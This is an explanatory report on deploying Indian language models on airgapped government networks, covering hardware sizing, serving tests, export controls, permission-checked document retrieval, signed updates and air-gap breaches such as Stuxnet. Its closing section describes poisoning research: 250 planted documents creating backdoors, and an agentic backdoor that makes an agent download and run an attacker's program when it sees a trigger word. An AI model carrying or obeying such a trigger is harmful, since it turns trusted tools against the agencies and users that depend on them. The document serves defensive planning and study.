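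At four bits per weight, EKA-1 would take up about 13.2 GB. Real four-bit files are larger because they include the step sizes and often keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives 18 GB for a good four-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model, a third more than the weights alone would need at four bits each. PrismML sells more extreme compression, so it has a reason to make four-bit files look large, but Dhīr 2B's four-bit file is also about a fifth larger than the same calculation gives. A four-bit EKA-1 would therefore probably take up 16 to 18 GB.

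| How the weights are stored | Weights | 100 full sessions | Total before working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 52.6 GB | 27.9 GB | 80.5 GB |
| 4 bits, bare sum | 13.2 GB | 27.9 GB | 41.1 GB |
| 4 bits, probable real file | 16–18 GB | 27.9 GB | 44–46 GB |

At four bits, the model and all hundred sessions fit easily on an 80 GB card. A small office could manage with a 24 GB graphics card, the sort found in an expensive desktop computer, which would have room for the weights and perhaps a dozen full sessions.

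PrismML says it has taken compression further, reducing a 27-billion-parameter Chinese model, Qwen3.6 27B, to 3.9 GB by allowing each weight only two values, and that the result fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each weight takes 1 bit, and storing the step sizes raises the average to 1.125. The same ratio would reduce EKA-1 to about 3.7 GB, but someone would have to compress it and then check how much accuracy it had lost.

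### What Soket's serving tests measured

Soket AI says speed is the project's clearest result so far. Its engineers ran EKA-1 and eight other open-weight models with 100 requests at once. In one set of tests, the prompts were 1,000 tokens long and the replies ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. In another, the replies stayed at 1,000 tokens and the prompts varied over the same range.

As replies grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, EKA-1's average time per token rose by only 23 per cent. At the longest length, it produced more tokens per second than any of the other models.

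| EKA-1's output speed at 64,000 generated tokens | With vLLM | With SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sarvam-30B | 3.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

The 23 per cent slowdown is about what one would expect from the design. When a GPU generates text for many users at once, it spends most of its time reading from memory. With 100 requests each selecting 6 of 128 experts, almost every expert is in use at each step, so the GPU reads nearly all 52.6 GB of weights. Averaged over a reply of 64,000 tokens, the cache for 100 users adds about 12.7 GB. After allowing for the Mamba-2 states, this extra reading gives a slowdown of a little over 20 per cent.

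A busy server loses part of the benefit of a mixture of experts. The GPU reads only 3.6 billion weights per token for a single user, but it has to read almost all of the model's weights to serve 100 users at once. It still does less arithmetic than it would for a conventional model of the same size.

Several conditions limit what a buyer can conclude from these results. Soket ran the tests itself, on an intermediate version of EKA-1. All the models ran at 16 bits except GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released compressed to about four bits, so the results don't show how fast a four-bit EKA-1 would be. EKA-1's lead over Nemotron also depends heavily on the serving program, and almost doubles when both models move from vLLM to SGLang.

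The claim of the highest speed is about long replies, so it may also matter less to a ministry than to a software company. A model writes 64,000 tokens when it works through a hard mathematical problem or repairs a large program. An official who asks about a long report needs the model to read a lot and write a few paragraphs, which is closer to Soket's second set of tests. EKA-1's small cache helps in both cases, but a buyer should ask for the long-prompt figures on the card it intends to buy.

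The tokenizer may bring a larger saving for Indian languages. Soket trained more than 200 candidate tokenizers for EKA-1 and chose one by counting how many tokens each needed for the same text. For the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, Soket reports that EKA-1's tokenizer uses 69 per cent fewer tokens than that of Qwen3, a Chinese model. The advantage over Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model is only 5 per cent, because Sarvam also designed its tokenizer for Indian languages.

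### Dhīr on a phone

Dhīr 2B needs none of this equipment. Its four-bit file is 1.21 GB, smaller than many mobile games. If Dhīr 5B compresses equally well, its file would be about 3 GB. Makhana Mornings points out that an app needs more memory than the file size, because the software and the stored conversation take up space.

ZenteiQ has so far offered little evidence that the models work on phones. ANI's launch report, carried by Webindia123, says they run on "tested mobile hardware" but doesn't name the phones or say how fast the models run. These details matter because a model that runs on a flagship phone with 12 GB of memory may run slowly, or not at all, on the cheaper phone a clerk in a remote district is likely to carry.

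The speed of a similar model gives a rough idea of how fast Dhīr 2B might run on a phone. Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* cites the developer's own figure of 30 tokens a second on a phone for a 2.6-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 256-token answer, or a couple of paragraphs in English, takes about nine seconds once the phone has read the question. Dhīr 2B is slightly smaller and uses only part of its weights for each token, so it could be faster, depending on how well ZenteiQ has adapted it to phone chips.

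The same model runs at 113 tokens a second on the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a powerful processor for laptops and small desktops, and at 220 on Apple's M5 Max. An office with electricity but no reliable internet would probably be better off with a good laptop, which can also run larger models.

Reading time matters more for the work officials have in mind for Dhīr. When the model has to answer from supplied passages, the phone must process them before it can write the first word, so a useful test would include a realistic prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* does this for other small models. It reports how long an iPhone 17 Pro or a Galaxy S26 Ultra takes to read 1,024 tokens and write 256, along with the peak memory used. Both phones have 12 GB of memory, and a model qualifies if it and the cache for an 8,000-token session fit in 8 GB.

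Both Dhīr models would probably qualify for the benchmark, but ZenteiQ isn't among the ten developers on the site's summary chart. One weakness of the benchmark is that Liquid AI measures the speeds and also has models in the ranking, though Artificial Analysis says it has independently validated Liquid's measuring process. If ZenteiQ submitted its models, buyers could at least compare their speed on a named phone with that of other models.

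### Whose chips these are

Both companies trained their models on American chips, ZenteiQ on Google's TPUs and Soket on Nvidia's H100s. Soket's final training run used about 794,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 896 GPUs, which is about 37 days of continuous work. The GPU-hour figure excludes earlier experiments and is roughly a twelfth of all the GPU-hours that the IndiaAI Mission had counted by August.

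A trained model can run on chips other than those used to train it, because its weights are numbers that any processor with enough memory and suitable software can use. If the United States banned all chip sales to India, an airgapped server already running in Delhi would keep working.

When a card fails, a company that rents computing can move to another machine within minutes, but an airgapped agency can't use outside capacity without moving its data there too. Each failed card would reduce the number of people the system could serve until a replacement arrived. An agency can protect itself for some years by buying spare cards along with the first ones, which is affordable if the system needs only one or two cards.

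An agency that had planned for 100 users couldn't easily serve 10,000. It could serve some additional users on its existing chips by using four-bit weights or limiting session length, but it would eventually need more chips.

An embargo would most hinder the training of a successor to EKA-1. A server with eight H100s would need more than 11 years to repeat EKA-1's final training run. The same server could fine-tune the model on an agency's own documents, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing. An agency could therefore keep adjusting EKA-1 during a long embargo, but the model would fall further behind new foreign ones.

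For ZenteiQ, this dependence continues after a release. *ZenteiQ boosts inference throughput with Google Gateway* (Sugue, 2026) describes the company's preparations for models of 9 and 35 billion parameters, which again rely on Google's cloud. Its computers generate practice problems in science and worked solutions, score the solutions and pass the verified ones to the training run. ZenteiQ has a fixed allocation of computing, so producing this data leaves less for training.

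The company made the process about four times faster by changing how it distributes requests among its machines. Output rose from 1.47 billion to 5.97 billion tokens a day for every 1,000 chips. The old system sent requests to each machine in turn, even if it was already busy with a long answer. The new one, a Google product, looks for a machine with spare capacity, preferably one that has already processed the same opening text. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the text in a batch of requests was identical, so this avoided a lot of repeated work.

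The routing system builds on open-source software called llm-d, so a ministry could use the same technique on a sealed network where many staff ask questions about the same manual. ZenteiQ's version, however, runs in Google's cloud. If Google suspended ZenteiQ's account, as Microsoft did with Nayara's, the released Dhīr models would keep working, but ZenteiQ would have to rebuild this process elsewhere before it could finish the larger models.

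### Export rules and Indian chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped US sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The older controls stayed in place. They focused on China and a number of other countries, and an ordinary Indian buyer didn't then need a licence for an H100.

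Even the abandoned rule would have exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs, far more than a ministry needs to run EKA-1 and nearly twice the size of the cluster that trained it. The cap would have mattered mainly to companies building very large data centres. This suggests that a ministry's small server is fairly safe from export controls of the usual kind, but that India's plans to train models as large as the leading American ones are much more exposed.

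A future rule could be stricter. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours and applied to friendly and hostile countries alike. A ministry that plans to buy its cards over five years needs the rules to stay favourable throughout, so it has a good reason to buy them all at the start.

India can't yet replace these chips with its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 using a process it classes with its 4-nanometre technology. Tata's large chip plant project at Dholera, in Gujarat, is for 28-nanometre and older processes, which are several generations behind. An Indian company could design its own AI chip and have TSMC make it, as Nvidia does. India would then depend less on American sellers, but would still rely on a foreign factory and probably on American design software.

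Small models offer a more immediate fallback, because they can run on ordinary processors. EKA-1 uses 3.6 billion weights for each token, so with a typical four-bit file the computer must read roughly 2.4 GB from memory per token. A desktop computer that reads 90 GB a second could produce at most about 37 tokens a second for one user, and probably fewer in practice. That would be too slow for a whole ministry but usable for one analyst. These processors also come mostly from American companies, but government offices already own many of them and would keep them under an embargo on AI chips.

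## Getting documents, updates and corrections into an isolated system

A finished model's weights don't change with use, so a model on a sealed network has no information about an agency's private files or about anything that happened after its training. Staff can add this information through document retrieval, which finds passages in an approved collection and gives them to the model with the question, or through fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the agency's own text. Retrieval is usually better for secret files, because staff can correct a document, or withhold it from one user, without changing the model.

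In an invented example, a technician at an army workshop is refitting a truck's hydraulic pump and asks in Hindi how tightly to fasten the mounting bolts. The 200-page manual is in English. Its first edition gave a torque of 45 newton-metres, but some bolts cracked, and the second edition lowered the figure to 38.

Pasting the whole manual in with the question won't work. At 500 tokens a page, its 200 pages come to 100,000 tokens, and EKA-1 can handle only 64K at once, including its answer. A model with a higher limit would still have to process every page to find one number, and the workshop has other manuals too.

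### From the manual to an answer

Staff prepare the truck manual before anyone asks about it. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes a Brazilian Air Force system that runs without an internet connection. The system cuts documents into passages of 1,024 tokens and stores each passage with its title and page number. Each passage shares 128 tokens with the next, so a cut is less likely to separate a table from its heading. Cut this way, the truck manual would give about 112 passages. An agency with revised manuals and secret annexes should also store each passage's edition and a list of who may read it.

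Diagrams need separate treatment. The Brazilian system reads their labels with text-recognition software and captions them with a small image model. Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, tried a different small image model on scanned flowcharts at a Romanian government agency and found that it invented plausible content. Plain text recognition read the labels correctly but jumbled their order, which is a safer error for a torque diagram.

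To make the passages searchable, another small model, called an embedding model, turns each one into a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the Brazilian system). Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists, even across languages. The program converts the technician's question in the same way and compares the question's list *q* with each passage's list *d*:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

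The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the lists. A score near 1 means the texts are about the same thing. A search can therefore match a Hindi question to an English passage even when they share no words.

This method is weaker on part numbers because it can barely distinguish two pumps whose codes differ by one digit. Ordinary keyword search has the opposite strengths. Mușetoiu's assistant, which helps the Romanian agency's support staff and sends no data outside, runs both searches and merges the rankings. Usually, this technique gives a passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other a score of 1/61 + 1/70. Merging the searches and adding rules that send each type of question to the right type of document raised the assistant's score on the agency's own test from 62 to 81 per cent.

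Mușetoiu also had to handle Romanian words typed both with and without accents. An Indian agency would have a bigger problem, because many people type Hindi in Latin letters. It should include questions typed this way in its tests.

The program should check the technician's clearance first, then search only the passages that this person may read. If it checked after searching, restricted passages could take up all the top results and leave the technician with nothing. A review, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), recommends a second check just before the text reaches the model. Both checks should be simple lookups in a table of permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a language model as the filter instead. It was right 85 per cent of the time on artificial data, which the paper says isn't good enough to deploy.

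A lookup works only if someone has labelled the text correctly, and many files mix open and secret paragraphs. *Contextual Candour* (2026) points out that a single label for the whole file either blocks too much or reveals too much, while splitting files more finely is impractical for large collections. It proposes that the model adjust the detail of its answer to the reader's clearance. This means showing the model secret text and relying on it to withhold some, which is riskier than using a permission check to keep the text out altogether. The office that issues the truck manual could publish a secret annex on armour as a separate file. Nobody will do this for every old file in the archive, so users will lose access to some harmless pages.

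After the search, the Brazilian system gives the 20 best passages to another model, which reads each one together with the question and scores it more carefully. The system then drops the weak matches and keeps at most five passages. Five passages come to about 5,000 tokens, a twentieth of the truck manual.

The serving program then gives EKA-1 these passages, labelled by edition and page, and tells it to answer in Hindi using only them. The technician should see "38 newton-metres", the edition and the page number. The program can attach the page number from its own records, so the model cannot make one up.

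It is also wise to keep the model from rewriting the figure. When Mușetoiu had a model summarise past database repairs as standard recipes, 23 of the 41 recipes contained destructive commands that were in none of the original records. The replacement copies the commands word for word from a real case, and the model writes only the explanation. The workshop's program could show the torque table from the manual next to the Hindi answer.

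None of this helps if the index still contains the first edition. Two pages that differ in a single number get almost the same similarity score, so the search could return either. Staff have to mark the first edition as withdrawn and exclude it from ordinary searches, though an accident investigator may still need an archived copy. They also have to clear any saved search results. The Brazilian system saves results for up to an hour to answer repeated questions faster, and it deletes them as soon as someone uploads a new version of a manual.

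The technician may also ask about something the manual doesn't cover. If no passage scores well enough, the program can report that the files have no answer without calling the model. A passage about a similar pump is harder to handle, because it can score well enough but contain a torque figure for the wrong part. The model then has to recognise that the passage doesn't answer the question. Mușetoiu found that small models don't reliably follow instructions to admit when they have no answer, and that some modified models made up legal thresholds despite explicit instructions to do so.

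Soket AI has published one relevant score for EKA-1. The model scored 86.0 on XQuAD-IN, which tests reading comprehension in Indian languages, and came fourth of eight models. Every question in that test has its answer in the passage, so the score doesn't show how often EKA-1 would decline to answer when the passage doesn't contain the answer. A buyer has to test this separately, and more thoroughly for the Dhīr models, which are weak at recalling facts.

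### How much evidence there is from sealed networks

Dantas and colleagues gave a ten-question multiple-choice test to their system and to four Brazilian image analysts, who could consult the manual. Both scored 8 out of 10. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average, and the system took 7.1 minutes on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. However, the questions covered the basics of radio waves and antennas, so a model could probably answer them from its training without any manual. The analysts hadn't yet worked with the system, so the pilot doesn't show whether it makes them faster or more accurate.

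India has at least one airgapped system of this type, the Army's EKAM platform. *Indian Army showcases dual use AI technologies at India AI Summit* (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2026) lists EKAM among applications in use and describes chat, translation, summaries and document retrieval on an airgapped cloud. One of its tools, Jigyasa, lets commanders ask questions about military doctrine and operational data (Organiser, *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army*, 2025). EKAM is probably unrelated to Soket's EKA-1 despite the similar names, since the Army was showing it more than eight months before Soket released EKA-1. The summit account has no figures on EKAM's accuracy and doesn't explain how the Army updates it.

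The software for an isolated system is easy to get. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025), written for US federally funded research centres, presents a free toolkit that suits airgapped networks. It uses local models for retrieval and other document work.

### Fine-tuning on secret files

Fine-tuning EKA-1 on the first edition of the truck manual would adjust its weights until it tended to answer 45. After the revision, staff would have to train it again, and it might still give the old figure. The model also couldn't reliably cite a page, because its weights hold no record of which document a fact came from. With retrieval, staff only need to refresh the index, an advantage that *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also stresses.

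Secrecy is the bigger problem, because a fine-tuned model can reproduce parts of its training text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the input text, not in the plans the models learned to write. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name correctly.

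A one-billion-parameter model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, though each count included repeats and covered 15 different names. The correct completions before fine-tuning show that some are lucky guesses at common names. For an eight-billion-parameter model, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The risk therefore varies a lot between models and is hard to predict. How often a name appeared in the reports explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it, so deleting repeated text would not reliably fix the problem.

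Differential privacy, which adds noise during training and limits the influence of each example, cut one measure of the leakage by more than 60 per cent, but the training was unstable and the results varied between runs. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a test that repeats phone numbers a known number of times in the training text and then tries to get the model to complete them. An agency could run this test on its own model with fake numbers. A model that reproduces them isn't safe to share, but passing the test doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a cleverer prompt might still extract the numbers.

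Nobody can show that a model's weights don't contain a secret from its training data, so the agency has to assume they do and protect the whole model at the level of its most highly classified source. A model fine-tuned on 900 restricted manuals and one secret report becomes a secret model, and a technician cleared only for restricted material loses access to it.

Clearance levels alone aren't enough, because two people with the same clearance may work on different projects. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a stricter rule, under which a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. In symbols, if A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the permitted users are

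A(d₁) ∩ A(d₂) ∩ … ∩ A(dₙ)

Each added document can only shrink this group, and with enough compartments nobody is left. The agency has to choose between including more documents and serving more users. The best combination is very hard to compute for a large organisation, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each existing access list, collect every document that everyone on it may read, and then add any other people who may read all of those documents. Microsoft, where they work, uses a version of this in a product that fine-tunes models for companies.

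Bhatt and colleagues think fine-tuning and retrieval work best together, because fine-tuning teaches a model specialist knowledge better than retrieval does and allows shorter prompts. A defence agency could sensibly fine-tune on unclassified material, such as report formats and technical vocabulary, and use retrieval for anything secret. When a technician moves to another post, staff can then update that person's access to secret material by changing one entry in the permissions table.

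The search index also needs guarding, because it contains the documents' text. But staff can keep a separate index for each clearance level and correct an index's contents. During a test, Mușetoiu's assistant revealed a technician's full name that the agency's masking software had missed. The agency masked such names and re-indexed about 1,000 affected passages in each table within minutes, before reloading the full set of support records. Removing a name from a model's weights would probably have required retraining the model.

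For smaller corrections, the Brazilian system turns users' complaints into standing instructions. When a tester gave an answer a low rating and asked for numbered lists, the program added this request to later prompts, and the model's answers used them within two exchanges. The system keeps up to 15 rules. At an agency, someone should approve each rule first, since one user's mistaken comment about a torque figure could otherwise affect other people's answers.

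### Taking an update across the gap

When the second edition of the truck manual comes out, the issuing office packages it with a list of the files and each file's fingerprint, or hash. This short number is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters even one character. The office signs the list with its secret key. The workshop's network already has the matching public key, which can verify the signature but can't create one. A valid signature shows who sent the package and that nobody has changed it since, but the manual can still contain errors.

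Staff first open the package on a machine that is not connected to the sealed network. They check the signature, scan the files for malicious content and confirm that the manual opens properly. They also test any new version of the serving program on a copy of the real system.

The package then crosses the gap by disc or through a one-way link. A write-once disc is safer than a USB stick that goes back and forth, because the stick could carry secrets out on its return trip. A one-way link, or data diode, is usually an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the outer end and only a receiver at the inner end. No signal can travel back, so the inner machine can't request missing data again. The sender therefore has to transmit extra data for repairing errors, and the receiver recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that everything arrived. At one gigabit per second, EKA-1's 52.6 GB of weights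 would take about seven minutes to send, but the work people do at each end takes much longer.

Inside the isolated system, staff build a new index next to the old one and run a fixed set of questions on it. Mușetoiu uses 21 real questions with 27 automatic checks, such as whether the answer has a citation and whether the assistant reports that it can't answer. The workshop's set should include the bolt question, for which the only acceptable answer is 38 and the right page. It should also include a question from a user who isn't cleared for the annex, and one that no manual answers. Staff should run the set several times, because the same model on the same GPU can give slightly different results each time.

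The test questions have to cover each kind of document separately. When Mușetoiu trained the Romanian agency's embedding model on old support tickets, the share of test questions for which the right ticket appeared in the top ten results rose from 66 to 85 per cent. For official documents, the same training lowered the figure from 88 to 85 per cent, which nobody noticed until Mușetoiu built a separate test for them. A second round of training, which added questions that a local model had written about those documents, restored the 88 per cent and kept the improvement for tickets.

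If the tests pass, staff switch users to the new index and keep the old one in case they need to roll back. A rollback must not restore withdrawn documents or permissions revoked in the meantime. If the new serving program crashes a week later, staff should restore the previous program but keep the second edition of the manual, or the technician will get 45 again. Replacing the embedding model is harder to reverse, because the new model's lists of numbers aren't comparable with the old model's. Staff have to re-index every document when they install the new model, and keep the old model and index together for a rollback.

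Most of the delay comes from waiting for approval, for a cleared person to carry the disc, or for the next scheduled transfer. If a site transfers updates once a month and then spends five days on checks and tests, an update takes 20 days on average to reach users and 35 at worst. A failed test can add another month. Some kinds of update do more harm than others when they are late.

| What is out of date | What happens in the meantime |
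|---|---|
| Manuals and rules | Users get withdrawn figures with a correct-looking citation |
| Threat data, such as lists of new malware and software flaws | Scanners and security analysts miss recent attacks |
| Security patches for the serving program, driver and operating system | Anyone who gets inside can use flaws that are already public |
| The model | Its general knowledge ages and its abilities fall behind newer models |

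An agency can reduce the harm by using a faster route for documents and threat data, which are small and change often, and a slower one for software and models. It should also show the date of the last update next to every answer. A technician who knows that the bolts have been cracking then has a reason to phone someone when the date shows that the index is five weeks old.

### What the vendor can no longer do

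The company behind a hosted model can see when its servers crash and fix a fault for all its customers at once. It can also screen requests for misuse, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Soket can't do any of this for a copy of EKA-1 on a sealed network, nor can it recall a faulty version. The agency using the model has to do this work with its own staff and records.

*AGL-1* (2026) sets out the minimum that a system should record each time it retrieves a document: the question, the user's identity, the decision to allow or refuse access and the reason for it, and the identity and version of each source. The version matters most in the bolt case. If a pump comes loose, an investigator can see which edition the technician's answer came from, then find everyone else who received the old figure and warn them.

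These logs can also reveal misuse, such as a user who keeps asking about annexes that the system has refused to show. But someone has to read them, preferably someone who doesn't run the system. The agency must guard the logs as carefully as the documents, because the logs contain the revealing questions that it kept from an outside provider.

Faults that cause no error message can last a long time. At the Romanian agency, the masking software mistook two common words for usernames and blanked them out everywhere. This damaged about 3,000 passages over eleven days before someone noticed the gaps in a retrieved passage. That system's developer worked at the agency, so such a fault could easily last longer on a sealed network run by staff who didn't build the software. Those staff should read a sample of answers every week.

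A second model can help grade answers. Mușetoiu couldn't send answers to a hosted model for grading, so the agency ran a 744-billion-parameter model overnight on an ordinary processor. It wrote only 0.2 to 0.3 tokens a second, and at that speed a couple of paragraphs take 14 to 21 minutes. A person then checked a third of its verdicts to see how reliable they were.

Reporting a fault to the vendor is also difficult, because the log that shows it may be classified. Staff have to reproduce the fault with unclassified text on the copy of the system outside the airgap, send that example to the vendor, and bring the fix in through the full update process. The alternative is to let the vendor's engineers on site, which requires security clearances and takes time to arrange.

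The Indian Navy wants to avoid this dependence. *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, a challenge from the defence ministry's innovation programme, iDEX, asks companies for a model that works on airgapped networks and handles different classification levels. The Navy would own the source code, training data and weights, and the company would have to train naval personnel to update, fine-tune and reinstall the model. The challenge also asks for reproducible builds, so that the Navy can compile the source code and confirm that the result is identical to the program the company supplied. These are requirements for a system the Navy doesn't yet have.

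The defence ministry has also signed a five-year contract under which Sarvam will design, develop and deploy AI applications for the armed forces and provide technical support, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). If any of these applications run on sealed networks, the speed of that support will depend largely on how many Sarvam engineers are cleared to enter the sites.

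## Which attacks an air gap stops and which it does not

An air gap stops attacks that need a live connection, including most hacking over the internet. It doesn't stop an attack that arrives inside a file, comes with the model or starts with someone who already has access.

An air gap stops interception over public networks because the model sends nothing over them. A spy would have to tap a cable on the site or pick up the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Encrypting the internal network and shielding the most sensitive rooms make both much harder.

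If an agency runs its own AI model, a break-in at an AI provider can't expose its questions, because the provider never receives them. But the agency must then protect the sensitive logs itself, and it may have fewer security specialists than Google or Microsoft. If its server were connected to the internet, a leak could be more likely than with a hosted service. An air gap reduces this risk by keeping foreign intruders from reaching the server over the internet.

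Intruders on a connected network usually look around, move to a more useful machine, copy files out and change their plan as they go. On an airgapped network, they have to put the whole plan into a program beforehand, get it inside and, if they want information, get that out. This is too difficult for most criminals, but a few governments have done it.

### Three breaches and what they reached

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and contractors' computers may have carried it in. It searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers, then changed the speed of the centrifuges they ran while showing the operators normal readings. It may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States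 and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this.

The attackers did not need a live connection because they knew the plant in detail and wanted to break machinery rather than steal files. Few groups could repeat such an attack, but a defence ministry has to plan for those that could.

The 2008 infection of US military networks by a program called agent.btz was espionage. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reported that an infected flash drive in one Defense Department computer led to "a significant compromise" of classified networks. According to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that the program spread undetected on both kinds of system and created "what amounted to a digital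 beachhead", as quoted by eWeek. His statement that data could pass from there to servers under foreign control does not establish that any did.

Whoever used that drive was probably just trying to do their job. An airgapped AI system also needs files from outside, such as new manuals and patches, and its transfer procedure does what the thumb drive did, but under supervision. The Pentagon banned flash drives after 2008 and later eased the ban, which suggests that a complete ban was hard to work under.

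India's best-known case occurred in 2019 at the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in Tamil Nadu. On 29 October a plant official dismissed reports of a cyberattack as false propaganda. The plant reasoned, according to The News Minute, that nobody could attack its control systems because they were airgapped. The next day NPCIL, the state company that runs the plant, admitted that malware had infected one of its computers. CERT-In had noticed the infection on 4 September. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) identifies the malware as the spyware Dtrack.

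According to The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant*, NPCIL said the infected computer was on an internet-connected network "used for administrative purposes". NPCIL said the critical internal network was isolated from this one and the plant's own systems were unaffected. The denial and the admission can therefore both be accurate, because the denial was about the reactor controls and the malware was on an administrative computer.

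If NPCIL's account is right, the air gap worked. The account comes from the operator and from specialists in the government department that oversees it, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The plant's claim on 4 November that its critical systems were "air-gapped and impossible to hack" went too far, since Natanz was also airgapped and was still hacked.

An air gap protects only the work that stays behind it. A ministry with an airgapped model will also have ordinary computers connected to the internet, as Kudankulam did. If an official has the model summarise a secret file and then retypes the summary into an email on one of those computers, spyware on that computer can read it.

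### Tampered software, insiders and stolen machines

Most of the software on an airgapped system comes from outside developers, any of whom may have been hacked. If an intruder changed a program before its developer signed it, the signature will still be valid. Stuxnet's makers instead signed some of its components themselves, using certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

An air gap prevents a tampered program from receiving instructions from its makers, but the program can still corrupt files or alter answers. An agency can check for tampering by running the serving program on a test machine outside the gap and watching for attempts to connect to unknown addresses. It should also check the file format of a model's weights, because some older formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. The newer safetensors format is safer because it stores only numbers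 and their labels. Staff should also read any extra code that a model requires.

Insiders already have access to the system inside the air gap, though the gap makes it harder for them to take out a large archive because they can't email it. But a document assistant makes secrets easier to collect, because a disloyal analyst can ask for a summary of a hundred files and photograph the screen. Permission checks on every search limit what each person can collect, and a cap on the number of questions slows collection down. Administrators are harder to guard against because they can change the permissions and delete the logs. The agency should copy the logs to a machine those administrators don't control and require two people to approve any transfer out of the system.

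An air gap does not protect the data on a stolen machine. The search index, the logs and any weights the agency has fine-tuned on secret text are valuable to a thief, but the original EKA-1 weights are not, because the thief could download them anyway. Disk encryption protects the valuable data well if the machine was switched off when it was stolen, but less well if it was running, because the key is then in memory.

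A phone running Dhīr is much easier to lose than a server. Companies often erase lost phones remotely, but a phone with no connection never receives the command. An offline phone should therefore hold only the few documents its user needs that week, and it should lock quickly.

### Backdoors learned in training

An air gap does not stop a backdoor planted in a model through data poisoning. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and an attacker who gets text into that collection can train the model to behave in a certain way when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The backdoor is spread through the model's weights, not added to its software, so a virus scanner won't detect it, and it crosses the air gap in a file with a valid signature.

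Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each size had about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and some of the smaller models had half or double that.

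The backdoor was simple. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. One likely reason the same number worked at every size is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

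The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned finished models, even after they increased the clean data a hundredfold. An agency that fine-tunes a model on a large archive therefore can't assume the good documents will offset a few poisoned ones from an insider.

These experiments are limited because gibberish is easy to produce and does little harm. Anthropic itself says the result concerns simple backdoors and "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

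Two papers from 2026 address the missing steps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether text planted in public web comments would reach a training set at all. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

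0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant a poisoned document would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 such documents would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. They could automate the commenting, though websites' spam defences might push the number of pages higher. The estimate covers only one developer's filters, which keep only English text.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, when this text made up 0.1 per cent of tokens, the largest model's preference shifted by 19.0 percentage points. Only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. The smallest model kept a larger share of the effect, which suggests that later training removes more of it from larger models.

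Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse for a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were again poisoned. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it saw a file path containing the word "anthropic".

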